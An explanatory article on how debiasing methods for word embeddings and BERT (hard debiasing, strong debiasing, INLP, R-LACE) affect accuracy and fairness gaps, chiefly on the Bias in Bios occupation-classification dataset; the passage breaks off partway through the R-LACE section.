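# Effects of Debiasing Pre-trained Language Models on Downstream Accuracy and Fairness

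## What debiasing changes, and how accuracy and fairness are measured

Debiasing a language model means changing the model, its training data or its outputs so that it associates social groups less strongly with stereotypes. A language model learns from large amounts of text which words tend to occur together, and that text mentions women alongside nursing, and men alongside surgery, more often than the reverse. Researchers have developed many methods for weakening such associations. The altered model matters mainly because people build other programs on it, such as ones that sort biographies by occupation, flag toxic comments or help decide who gets a loan. Evaluating it therefore means asking whether it still does its job as well as the original did and whether it treats groups of people more fairly.

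### How a language model comes to do a job

The simplest models covered here are static word embeddings, such as Word2vec and GloVe. These give each word in their dictionary one vector, a list of perhaps 100 numbers, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. A word's vector is the same in every context, so "stick" has the same vector in "a stick" and "stick to the plan". The geometry of the vectors also reflects gender. According to *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2016 that "man" and "woman" fall along the same axis as "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

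Contextual models compute a new vector for each word from the sentence around it. The best known is BERT, released in 2018 and used in most of the older debiasing experiments. BERT learns general knowledge of language in pre-training, when a program hides some of the words in a huge body of text, usually about 15%, and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers, also called parameters) until the model predicts the hidden words well. The model learns stereotypes the same way it learns grammar, because both are regularities in which words occur together. When Delobelle and colleagues hid the first word of a sentence that ended "is a doctor", BERT gave "He" a probability of 0.615. Part of that figure probably reflects how common "he" is in English generally, so some tests of bias correct for a word's baseline probability.

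A pre-trained model still has to learn its downstream task, the job it will be used for. *BERT* (2018) distinguishes two ways to do this. In fine-tuning, developers add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples of the task, such as biographies labelled with occupations, and all the model's weights can change. In the feature-based approach, they freeze the pre-trained model and train only a separate classifier on the vectors it produces. Generative models such as the GPT series, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, also made prompting practical. In prompting, a user describes the task in words and the model writes an answer without any change to its weights.

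This choice matters for debiasing because a frozen model keeps whatever changes a debiasing method made, while fine-tuning can undo them and add biases from the labelled examples.

### Where debiasing can act

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, sorts debiasing methods by whether they change the model's inputs, its training, its behaviour when it runs, or its finished outputs. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compares five methods that illustrate this classification.

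Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) changes the training data by swapping words that mark a group, so that a sentence about a doctor and "his" patients also appears with "her" patients. The model then trains further on the rebalanced text. Dropout changes the weights through an extra round of pre-training that randomly switches off more of the network than usual. SentenceDebias and Iterative Nullspace Projection change the internal vectors by subtracting the part that encodes a trait such as gender. Self-Debias changes the outputs by lowering the probability of words that a prompt for discriminatory text would make more likely.

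Self-Debias does not change the model's weights or vectors. Meade and colleagues therefore could not test it on classification tasks, because a classifier built on the "debiased" model would be the same as one built on the original. The other four methods are forms of upstream mitigation, which means they are applied before anyone adapts the model to a task. If upstream mitigation works, one team can debias a model once and every application built on it benefits, including those whose developers never think about fairness.

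### Three things to test

Whether upstream mitigation does work depends on what one measures, and researchers measure three different things.

Intrinsic bias is bias in a model's vectors or word probabilities, measured apart from any application. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures, for example, whether the vectors of female words lie closer to family words than to career words, compared with those of male words. SEAT extends this test to whole sentences. StereoSet presents sentences with a gap and records how often a model gives a stereotypical completion ("our housekeeper is Mexican") a higher probability than an anti-stereotypical one ("our housekeeper is American"). CrowS-Pairs records the same preference between two nearly identical sentences, one expressing a stereotype about a disadvantaged group and the other contradicting it. One pair, for example, replaces "trailers"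 with "mansions" in a sentence about where alcoholics live. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, classifies WEAT as an embedding-based metric and StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs as probability-based metrics. A further family of metrics scores text that the model generates.

Task accuracy is how often an application built on the model gets the right answer. Downstream bias, which many papers call extrinsic bias, is a difference between groups in how well or how favourably that application treats them. Measuring it requires an actual application and people sorted into groups. Intrinsic tests take much less work, which partly explains their popularity, but Delobelle and colleagues found that many of them are incompatible with one another and depend heavily on the choice of template sentences and word lists. They recommended that researchers focus on fairness in downstream tasks.

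### Task accuracy: the GLUE benchmark

Experiments on debiasing have usually measured accuracy with GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it from nine existing English datasets, all of which involve judging a single sentence or a pair of sentences.

| Task | What the model has to determine | Training examples | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
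| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 | accuracy |
| MRPC | whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 | accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 | accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 7,000 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
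| MNLI | whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or neither | 393,000 | accuracy |
| QNLI | whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question | 105,000 | accuracy |
| RTE | whether one sentence entails another | 2,500 | accuracy |
| WNLI | whether a reading of an ambiguous pronoun follows from the sentence | 634 | accuracy |

Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and it suits tasks in which one answer is much more common than the other. The overall GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores, so the 634 examples of WNLI count as much as the 393,000 of MNLI. A task with two measures contributes their mean. The calculation doesn't separate results by social group, so a model could misread sentences about women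 far more often than sentences about men and still get the same average as if its errors were evenly spread.

GLUE remained difficult for about a year. The best systems scored around 70 at its launch, and BERT later reached 80.2. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, then estimated human performance at 87.1. This estimate was deliberately conservative because their annotators were non-experts who learned each task from short instructions and 20 examples. By early July 2019 the best model scored 88.4, and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, declared the original benchmark no longer suitable for quantifying progress. On 1 January 2022, Vega v1, described in *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023), led the leaderboard with 91.3, and the next four systems were all within 0.3 points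 of it.

That is saturation as Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define it in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, meaning that the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed score. They found it in 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they analysed. *NeoBERT* (2025) also criticises GLUE's content because four of its nine datasets test entailment, several are small, and some labels are ambiguous, all of which makes overfitting easy. GLUE is still used to compare small models. *ModernELECTRA* (November 2026) reported a score of 86.0 on the development data for a model with 31 million parameters, against 83.5 for a close competitor.

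Saturation does limited harm to debiasing experiments, because they compare a model with an altered copy of itself, and a copy of BERT has plenty of room to get worse. But saturation does weaken the conclusion that debiasing causes no loss of ability. A model that keeps its GLUE score has kept its skill at short classification problems that the best systems of 2019 already handled about as well as untrained people. GLUE has no tasks that involve writing text or reading a long document, so it would not reveal a loss of those abilities.

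### Downstream bias: biographies and occupations

The most widely shared test bed for downstream bias is Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) extracted from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, kept the 28 most frequent occupations and removed duplicates. This left 397,340 biographies with a median length of 72 tokens. Professors have the most biographies, at 118,400, and rappers the fewest, at 1,406. Because people usually write professional biographies in the third person, the researchers could infer a binary gender for each subject from the pronouns, which they acknowledge erases anyone outside the two categories. The job title in the first sentence is the correct label, and the classifier has to predict it from the rest of the biography.

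Occupation classification serves as a stand-in for recruitment. Recruiters often browse people's websites to work out what they currently do, and software that advertises vacancies or searches for candidates has to do the same automatically. *Social Norm Bias* (2021) also mentions targeted job advertisements as a use of occupation classification. If such software fails to recognise that a woman is a surgeon, she never sees the advertisement or appears in the recruiter's search. The stand-in is imperfect because the classifier identifies a job that somebody already holds, while a recruiter judges who would do a new job well. The dataset also contains no equivalent of an interview or an offer.

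De-Arteaga and colleagues trained several classifiers, the simplest of which used only the set of words in a biography. It correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons in the test data and 54.5% of the female ones. As a result, women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those correctly identified. In general, the ratio of women to men among the people correctly identified equals their ratio in the occupation multiplied by the ratio of their recognition rates, so the imbalance grows whenever the smaller group also has the lower recognition rate. Across the 28 occupations, the share of women in an occupation had a correlation of 0.85 with the difference between women's and men's recognition rates. In a simulation where the people correctly identified in each round became the next round's candidates, the minority's share shrank every round.

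Deleting names, pronouns and titles from the biographies, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call "scrubbing", narrowed the gaps without closing them, and accuracy barely fell. The correlation fell only to 0.74, and a separate classifier could still predict the subject's gender from the scrubbed text 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the remaining words, such as "husband" and "women", also indicate gender, and too many words correlate with gender to delete them all.

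### Three fairness gaps

Quantifying observations like those about the surgeons requires a definition of fairness, and the experiments use three. In these definitions, Y is the true label, Ŷ is the classifier's prediction and A is the group. P(… | …) is the probability of what comes before the bar, given what comes after it. A label of 1 means the positive class, such as "surgeon" or "creditworthy", and 0 means everything else.

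The true positive rate gap (TPR gap) compares the share of each group's true members of a class whom the classifier recognises:

TPR gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = woman) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = man)

For the surgeons above, the gap is 0.545 − 0.71 = −0.165. Each of the 28 occupations has such a gap, and in a plain average, an advantage for women among nurses would offset an advantage for men among surgeons. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, therefore average the absolute values of the gaps.

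The demographic parity gap ignores the true label and compares how often each group receives the positive prediction:

Demographic parity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man)

Demographic parity is related to the "four-fifths rule" in American employment practice. As *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) quotes it, the rule requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The same paper notes the main objection to demographic parity: it rules out a perfect classifier when the true label is more common in one group. Suppose 20 of 1,000 women and 120 of 1,000 men are surgeons. A classifier that makes no errors labels 2% of the women and 12% of the men as surgeons, a gap of 0.10. *Ethical Adversaries* (2020) raises the converse problem, that a system can satisfy parity while selecting unqualified people from one group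 and passing over qualified ones. Both objections depend on trusting the labels. If past discrimination helped determine who became a surgeon or who was judged creditworthy, a classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly also reproduces the discrimination.

Equalized odds, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), allows the prediction to depend on group only through the true label. It adds to the TPR gap a second difference, in false positive rates:

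False positive rate gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = woman) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = man)

Equalized odds requires the group differences in true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) to both be zero, a condition that a perfect classifier always meets. Some studies report the larger of the two absolute differences as a single equalized odds gap, while others report their average or sum, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. The FPR difference matters most when a positive prediction does harm. For example, a toxic comment filter may flag harmless remarks because they contain the word "gay" and still have no TPR gap.

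### Why accuracy and fairness need separate answers

Two classifiers can be equally accurate but have different TPR gaps, because accuracy counts correct answers regardless of gender. In a hypothetical test on 100 women and 100 men, all surgeons, classifier A recognises 60 of the women and 78 of the men. Its accuracy is 69% (138 of 200), and its TPR gap is 0.18 in favour of the men. Classifier B recognises 69 of each, so its accuracy is also 69%, but its gap is zero. A zero gap doesn't imply high accuracy. A classifier that recognised 30 of the women and 30 of the men would also have a gap of zero, and its accuracy would be 30%.

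A debiased model can therefore keep its accuracy and become less fair, or become fairer by performing worse for every group. Prost and colleagues trained four occupation classifiers on Bias in Bios that differed only in how they treated gender in the text or the word vectors. Accuracy stayed between 80.4% and 81.8%, while the average TPR gap ranged from 0.069 to 0.119. A lower score on WEAT or StereoSet does not show whether a classifier has become fairer, since neither test involves a classifier or its errors.

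## Gender-debiased word embeddings that made occupation classification less fair

Prost and colleagues measured four TPR gaps, and the largest, 0.119, came from the classifier whose word vectors they had debiased with the best-known method of the time. The classifier built on the original vectors had a gap of 0.091. Although the method removes gender associations from words such as "nurse", it made the classifier treat men and women less equally. This happened because of which words the method changes and which it deliberately leaves alone.

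### Hard debiasing, step by step

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues introduced the method, known as hard debiasing, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). They worked mainly with 300-dimensional Word2vec vectors, trained on Google News and scaled to length 1. They wanted words with no gender by definition, such as "nurse", to be equally close to "he" and "she", while words such as "queen" stayed female.

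The first step is to find a gender direction, the line through the vector space along which female and male words differ most. A single pair of words would give a poor estimate because words have other uses (people can "man" a station or "grandfather" a regulation). Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John". If fᵢ and mᵢ are the vectors of the female and male word in pair i, the gender direction is the vector g of length 1 that maximises

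Σᵢ ((fᵢ − mᵢ) · g)²

The dot product, written "·", multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Because g has length 1, w · g measures how far a word's vector w extends along the gender direction. This number is the word's gender component. If g points towards the female words, a positive component means the word leans female.

The second step, neutralizing, removes the gender component from every neutral word and scales the result back to length 1 (the double bars stand for length):

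w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

This debiasing method requires deciding which words are gender-neutral. Because gender-specific words were easier to list, Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 of them, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 words from a vocabulary of 3 million. They treated all other words as neutral.

The third step, equalizing, deals with pairs such as "he" and "she". These can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the gender direction, so a neutralized word may still lie closer to one of them. For a pair with the mean vector μ, let ν = μ − (μ · g)g, which is the mean without its gender component. The new vectors are

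female word = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

male word = ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

The two words are now mirror images that differ only in their gender component.

A two-dimensional example shows why the method needs both of the last two steps. Let the first coordinate be the gender component and the second everything else, with "she" at (0.8, 0.6), "he" at (−0.28, 0.96) and "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8). The similarity of "nurse" to "she" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and its similarity to "he" is only 0.60. Neutralizing moves "nurse" to (0, 1), which reverses the bias: the similarity is now 0.60 to "she" and 0.96 to "he". Equalizing fixes this. The mean of the pair is (0.26, 0.78), so ν is (0, 0.78), "she" moves to (0.63, 0.78) and "he" to (−0.63, 0.78). "Nurse" now has a similarity of 0.78 to both. (With two dimensions, "doctor" and "nurse" would both land on (0, 1). In 300 dimensions they have plenty of room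 left to differ.)

Gendered words keep a gender component so that the vectors still support sensible analogies, such as "she is to grandmother as he is to grandfather". Debiasing worked well by the measures Bolukbasi and colleagues chose. They generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" from the vectors and asked crowd workers to rate them. A majority of raters judged 19% of the analogies stereotyped before debiasing and 6% after. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the debiased ones with "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by at most 0.4 points. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that applications could use the debiased vectors without amplifying gender bias, but they did not test this in an application.

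### Four classifiers

Prost and colleagues, including Bolukbasi, ran that check in 2019. They randomly split the biographies in Bias in Bios into about 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. They represented each word as a GloVe vector of 100 numbers and froze these vectors so that training on occupations could not alter them. A recurrent neural network, which processes text word by word, read each biography in both directions. An attention layer then weighted some words more than others, and a final layer predicted one of the 28 occupations.

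The first classifier received the full text and plain GloVe vectors. The second also received plain vectors, but Prost and colleagues scrubbed its text. They removed the first names, pronouns and titles that De-Arteaga and colleagues had deleted, along with the words in Bolukbasi's equalizing pairs. The third classifier used hard-debiased vectors.

The fourth used a variant that Prost and colleagues called strong debiasing. It removes the gender component from every word in the vocabulary, including "he" and "she", and then merges each equalizing pair into a single vector. The classifier can still detect a pronoun, which scrubbing would have deleted, but can't identify its gender.

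| Condition | Average TPR gap | Average true negative rate gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GloVe vectors, full text | 0.091 | 0.0031 | 0.818 |
| Plain GloVe vectors, scrubbed text | 0.070 | 0.0024 | 0.804 |
| Hard-debiased vectors, full text | 0.119 | 0.0037 | 0.807 |
| Strongly debiased vectors, full text | 0.069 | 0.0023 | 0.817 |

The true negative rate gap is the same size as the false positive rate gap. It is tiny here because most occupations are rare, so a classifier rarely mislabels someone as, for example, a chiropractor. The four conditions rank in the same order on this gap as on the TPR gap.

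Hard debiasing widened the true positive rate (TPR) gap by 31%, from 0.091 to 0.119. Prost and colleagues report a 20% increase in their text, which does not match their table. They may have quoted the wrong column, since the true negative rate gap rose by about 20%, from 0.0031 to 0.0037. Strong debiasing narrowed the TPR gap by 24% and lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Scrubbing narrowed the gap by almost as much but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

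These are single figures without error bars, and some of the groups behind them are small. The dataset has 136 female rappers, of whom about 20 would fall in the test data. If the classifier got one more of them right, the recognition rate for female rappers would rise by 5 percentage points, and the average gap over 28 occupations would change by about 0.002. The count of 136 assumes that the female and male column headings in the paper's table of biographies are swapped, which is almost certainly the case. The table lists 11,637 female and 2,023 male surgeons, and 1,738 female and 17,263 male nurses. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in their test data, and 2,023 is 14.8% of the total here. The swap does not affect the results, because the TPR gap is an absolute difference.

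That is more than the difference between scrubbing and strong debiasing, so the experiment doesn't support ranking one above the other on fairness. The 0.028 increase from hard debiasing is much harder to dismiss, because it equals about 16 such changes, all in the same direction. Still, retraining the neural network from a different random start would give somewhat different results, and only repeated runs could show how much of the increase would remain.

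### Why cleaner vectors carried a clearer signal

Prost and colleagues explain the wider gap as a side effect of removing noise. They defined a biography's gender component as the average gender component of its words. With plain GloVe vectors, this was −0.166 on average for men's biographies and −0.138 for women's. Both are negative because the vocabulary of these biographies leans male. The values varied so much within each gender that the two distributions largely overlapped, so a biography's gender component was a poor guide to whether its subject was a man or a woman.

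The gendered and neutral words gave different results when averaged separately. The average over the gendered words split the biographies cleanly, with men below zero and women above it. The average over the neutral words differed only slightly, at −0.159 for men and −0.148 for women, with a large overlap. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, so they dominate the overall average. But they contribute only roughly 0.95 × 0.011, or 0.010, of the total difference of 0.028 between men and women, so the other 5% of the words supply nearly two-thirds of it.

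Hard debiasing sets the gender component of that 95% to zero. This removes most of the noise along the gender direction and leaves the signal from words such as "she" and "Mr", which reliably indicate the subject's gender. Equalizing may sharpen the contrast further, because it moves the whole difference between "he" and "she" onto the gender direction, and the formulas imply that the two vectors never end up closer together than they started. In the two-dimensional example, their gender components were 1.08 apart before equalizing and 1.25 apart after.

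A classifier can use such a signal because gender helps predict occupation in the training data. If most surgeons there are men, the classifier treats "she" as evidence against "surgeon" and misses more of the women who are surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues had already shown that gendered words directly influence predictions. When they deleted first names and swapped the other gendered words in the test biographies, the predicted occupation changed for 12.2% of the biographies with a classifier that averaged word vectors, and for 4.6% with a recurrent one.

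Prost and colleagues measured how much gender information each classifier had absorbed by training a probe, a simple second classifier that tries to predict the subject's gender from the first one's final internal vector. The probe was right 86% of the time with plain GloVe, 68% with scrubbed text, 88% with hard-debiased vectors and 66% with strongly debiased ones. The TPR gaps follow the same order, which supports the explanation, but the sizes match less well. Scrubbing lowered the probe's accuracy by 18 points and the TPR gap by 0.021, while hard debiasing raised the accuracy by only 2 points and the gap by 0.028. The total amount of gender information therefore can't fully explain the gaps, and how easily the classifier can use that information may matter more.

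The drop in accuracy from 0.818 to 0.807 is also puzzling, because a clearer gender signal should help a classifier whose training data link gender to occupation. Strong debiasing removes more information but barely reduced accuracy. Prost and colleagues do not explain these results. They tuned the network's settings for plain GloVe and reused them for the other conditions, which could have put any altered input at a disadvantage, but that would apply to strong debiasing as well.

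An ablation tested the two halves of strong debiasing separately. Merging the pairs without removing the gender direction reduced the TPR gap from 0.091 to 0.080. Removing the gender direction from all words without merging the pairs increased it to 0.103. Doing both gave the smallest gap, 0.069. Accuracy stayed between 0.815 and 0.817 throughout.

The noise explanation does not fit the increase to 0.103 neatly, because the gendered words had also lost their gender component in that condition. Prost and colleagues suggest that removing one direction does not deal properly with explicitly gendered words. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) make this plausible in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, a later geometric analysis of the differences between paired words such as "he" and "she". They found that the leading direction accounted for about 48% of the variation in these differences, and the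 first five directions together for nearly 80%. A network can learn to tell "he" from "she" using any of the directions that remain, but it cannot tell them apart if the two words are merged. This explains why removing one direction might fail to improve fairness, but not why it would reduce it. The rise is only 0.012, so chance is a serious possibility.

### Whether debiasing removes bias or hides it

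A few months before this experiment, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) had argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that hard debiasing mostly hides bias. They considered the gender direction a good indicator of a word's bias, but not the bias itself. Debiasing barely changes the distances between gender-neutral words, so words with the same stereotype stay close together. After debiasing, for example, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

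They tested this on the hard-debiased Word2vec vectors, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original vectors and used an algorithm with no gender information to sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original lean 99.9% of the time before debiasing and 92.5% after. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict each word's original lean and tested it on 4,000 others. Debiasing lowered its accuracy only from 98.25% to 88.88%. They warned that a résumé classifier could use such cues to learn a preference for men from past hiring decisions, even without data on the applicants' gender.

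Others have confirmed the leftover clustering, but its strength varies. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, repeated the clustering test and got accuracies of 74% to 80% for hard-debiased Word2vec vectors and 59% to 68% for GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, depending on the number of words, where chance is 50%. Kresin and colleagues found in GloVe, Word2vec and fastText that removing one direction cut the average gender component of neutral words to nearly zero, while the associations measured by WEAT declined slowly and unevenly. Each further direction they removed also changed which words were neighbours, so more thorough removal damages the information about meaning in the vectors.

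The biography experiment supports the practical part of Gonen and Goldberg's argument, since hard debiasing scores almost perfectly on its own definition of bias but did not make the classifier fairer. But Prost and colleagues propose a different cause. Gonen and Goldberg were concerned with neutral words that keep their stereotyped neighbours. If those words had been the only problem, hard debiasing should have left the TPR gap roughly unchanged. The gap grew, most likely because of the gendered words, which Gonen and Goldberg had excluded from their main tests.

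The clustering test could not have revealed this. Hard and strong debiasing differ only in how they treat gendered words. Wang and colleagues left those words out of the test, so both methods received the same clustering score. In the biography experiment, one had a TPR gap of 0.119 and the other 0.069.

The gap that remained after strong debiasing fits Gonen and Goldberg's account better. The probe still identified the subject's gender 66% of the time, compared with about 54% for always guessing "man". Some of this information must come from words that no list of gender pairs covers. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their recurrent classifier gave more attention weight to the word "women" when trained on scrubbed text than when pronouns were available. First names are another likely source. Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*,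 argue that stereotypical names, more than gendered words, cause the clustering in static embeddings. Strong debiasing removes the gender direction from names, but most names have no counterpart to merge with. Prost and colleagues did not test how much of the remaining gap any of these sources explains.

Scrubbing also leaves gender information behind, even with newer embeddings. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested nine embedding models on 24,000 synthetic résumés. A classifier given the original texts, along with data such as education and experience, predicted the applicant's gender with 97% to 99.5% accuracy. After scrubbing, its accuracy was still 75% to 80%. Accuracy with GloVe fell from 97.6% to 75.7%, while a large OpenAI embedding model had the highest accuracy after scrubbing,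 at 80.2%. Richer representations of the text may preserve more of the indirect clues to gender.

Such clues can matter even when the TPR gap is small. According to *Social Norm Bias*, occupation classifiers that satisfy group fairness criteria still favour biographies written in a conventionally masculine way when the occupation is male-dominated. This also disadvantages men who write in a less masculine style, and averages for each gender do not show that disadvantage.

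### A task on which hard debiasing helped

Hard debiasing does not always make a program less fair. In coreference resolution, a program works out which person or thing a pronoun refers to. Researchers test these programs for bias with sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and the same sentence with "she". A biased program identifies the right person more often when the pronoun fits the gender stereotype of the occupation.

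Wang and colleagues trained the same coreference program on different versions of GloVe and compared its F1 scores on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. On sentences like the one above, the difference was 29.0 points with plain vectors, 19.7 with hard debiasing and 10.4 with strong debiasing. On a second type of sentence, it fell from 15.2 points to 2.3 with hard debiasing and 3.6 with strong debiasing. F1 on ordinary text hardly changed, at 66.5, 66.2 and 66.0. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) also found that debiased embeddings reduced bias in coreference. CDA, which swaps gendered words in the training text, reduced it by as much or more and lowered accuracy less.

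The results probably differ between the tasks because the bias enters in different places. A coreference program must match "she" with "physician" or "secretary", and hard debiasing makes each occupation word equally similar to "he" and "she". In the biography task, the occupation is an output label and has no word vector to debias. The classifier learns from its training examples how strongly "she" counts for or against each label, and it can do this whenever the vectors for "she" and "he" differ.

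The evidence that debiasing increased unfairness comes from a single experiment with one English dataset, two genders and one set of frozen GloVe vectors. Prost and colleagues wanted to repeat it on other datasets and identity groups. Their remedy also depends on static embeddings, where "she" has one vector that a developer can merge with the vector for "he". In a contextual model such as BERT, each word's vector also includes information from the surrounding words, so merging the vocabulary entries for the two pronouns would not remove gender information that comes from other words, such as names.

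## Removing gender information from a model's internal vectors

An alternative to merging word pairs is to use data to find the gender information. Given biographies labelled by gender, a simple classifier can find directions in BERT's vectors that separate men from women, and a projection can then remove those directions.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It starts by training a linear classifier, which predicts gender from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. Let w be the list of weights, scaled to length 1, so that a biography with the vector x gets the score w · x. The vectors that score exactly zero make up the classifier's nullspace. INLP moves every vector to the nearest point in the nullspace:

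x′ = Px, where P = I − wwᵀ

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and wwᵀ extracts the part of a vector that lies along w. The formula is therefore equivalent to x′ = x − (w · x)w, the same subtraction that hard debiasing uses to neutralize a word, except that w comes from labelled examples.

For a two-dimensional example, let w be (0.8, 0.6), and let a woman's biography have the vector (2, 1) and a man's (−2, 1). Their scores are 2.2 and −1, so the classifier can separate them. The rows of P are (0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.64). Multiplying by P moves the woman's vector to (0.24, −0.32) and the man's to (−1.2, 1.6), and both now score 0. But the vectors still differ in their position along the direction (0.6, −0.8), which is 0.4 for the woman and −2 for the man. If other biographies follow this pattern, a new classifier can predict gender from this position.

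INLP therefore trains a second classifier on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender. Each round removes one dimension. A second round would reduce every vector in this example to zero, but vectors in the standard BERT-base model have 768 dimensions, which allows many more rounds.

Learned directions remove gender information more effectively than directions defined by word pairs such as "she" and "he". After Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten directions defined by such pairs from GloVe vectors, a linear classifier could still identify a word's gender lean 80.7% of the time. After ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions, the classifier's accuracy was 54.4%.

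### Results on the biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues then applied INLP to Bias in Bios with three representations: a bag of words, which only counts the words in a biography (100 rounds of INLP); the sum of the biography's FastText word vectors (150 rounds); and a single vector from BERT's last layer (300 rounds). They kept FastText and BERT frozen and trained a linear classifier to predict occupation from the projected vectors.

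They also adapted the algorithm to the TPR gap. A projection can hide gender across the whole dataset but leave it detectable within one occupation, such as nursing, so in each round they trained the gender classifier on biographies from a single randomly chosen occupation.

| Representation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
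| FastText | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

The researchers calculated these gaps as root mean squares, squaring the gap for each occupation, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives large gaps more weight than the plain average that Prost and colleagues used, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

INLP roughly halved the TPR gap for FastText and BERT but lowered their accuracy by more than five percentage points. For BERT, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its TPR gap fell from 0.883 to 0.470. Accuracy rose for the bag of words, which is odd because a projection can't add information. The projection may have reduced overfitting in a representation with one dimension for every word in the vocabulary.

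### Why accuracy falls when gender and occupation are correlated

Removing gender information lowers accuracy partly because the classifier had been using gender to help predict occupation.

The rest comes from clues that indicate both gender and occupation. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) found in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* that words such as "software" and "computers" appear disproportionately in men's biographies. These words are also good evidence that someone is a software engineer, so a projection that removes their association with men can also remove some of that evidence.

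Ravfogel and colleagues used tweets to test the effect of correlation directly. The task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the protected attribute was whether its author wrote in African American or Standard American English, which serves as a proxy for race in the dataset. The researchers kept both groups and both sentiments equally common overall but varied the share of happy tweets that came from African American English writers, with the reverse mix among sad tweets.

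| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

INLP lowered accuracy by one point when dialect and sentiment were unrelated and by 17 points when they were strongly correlated. Accuracy before INLP rose with the imbalance, which suggests that the test tweets had the same mix as the training tweets. If so, dialect alone would predict sentiment correctly 80% of the time in the last row, and much of the 84% accuracy before INLP may have come from dialect. But the 67% accuracy after INLP is well below the 76% that the classifier achieved when dialect and sentiment were unrelated, so INLP probably also removed information about sentiment itself.

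### Removing one direction instead of hundreds

INLP also removes more than it needs to. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton et al., 2022) presented R-LACE, which trains a linear classifier to predict gender while training a projection to prevent it from doing so. The projection can remove only a fixed number of dimensions, and one was enough. On frozen BERT vectors, R-LACE cut the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.3% to 52.5%, about chance, while one round of INLP left it at 99.0%.

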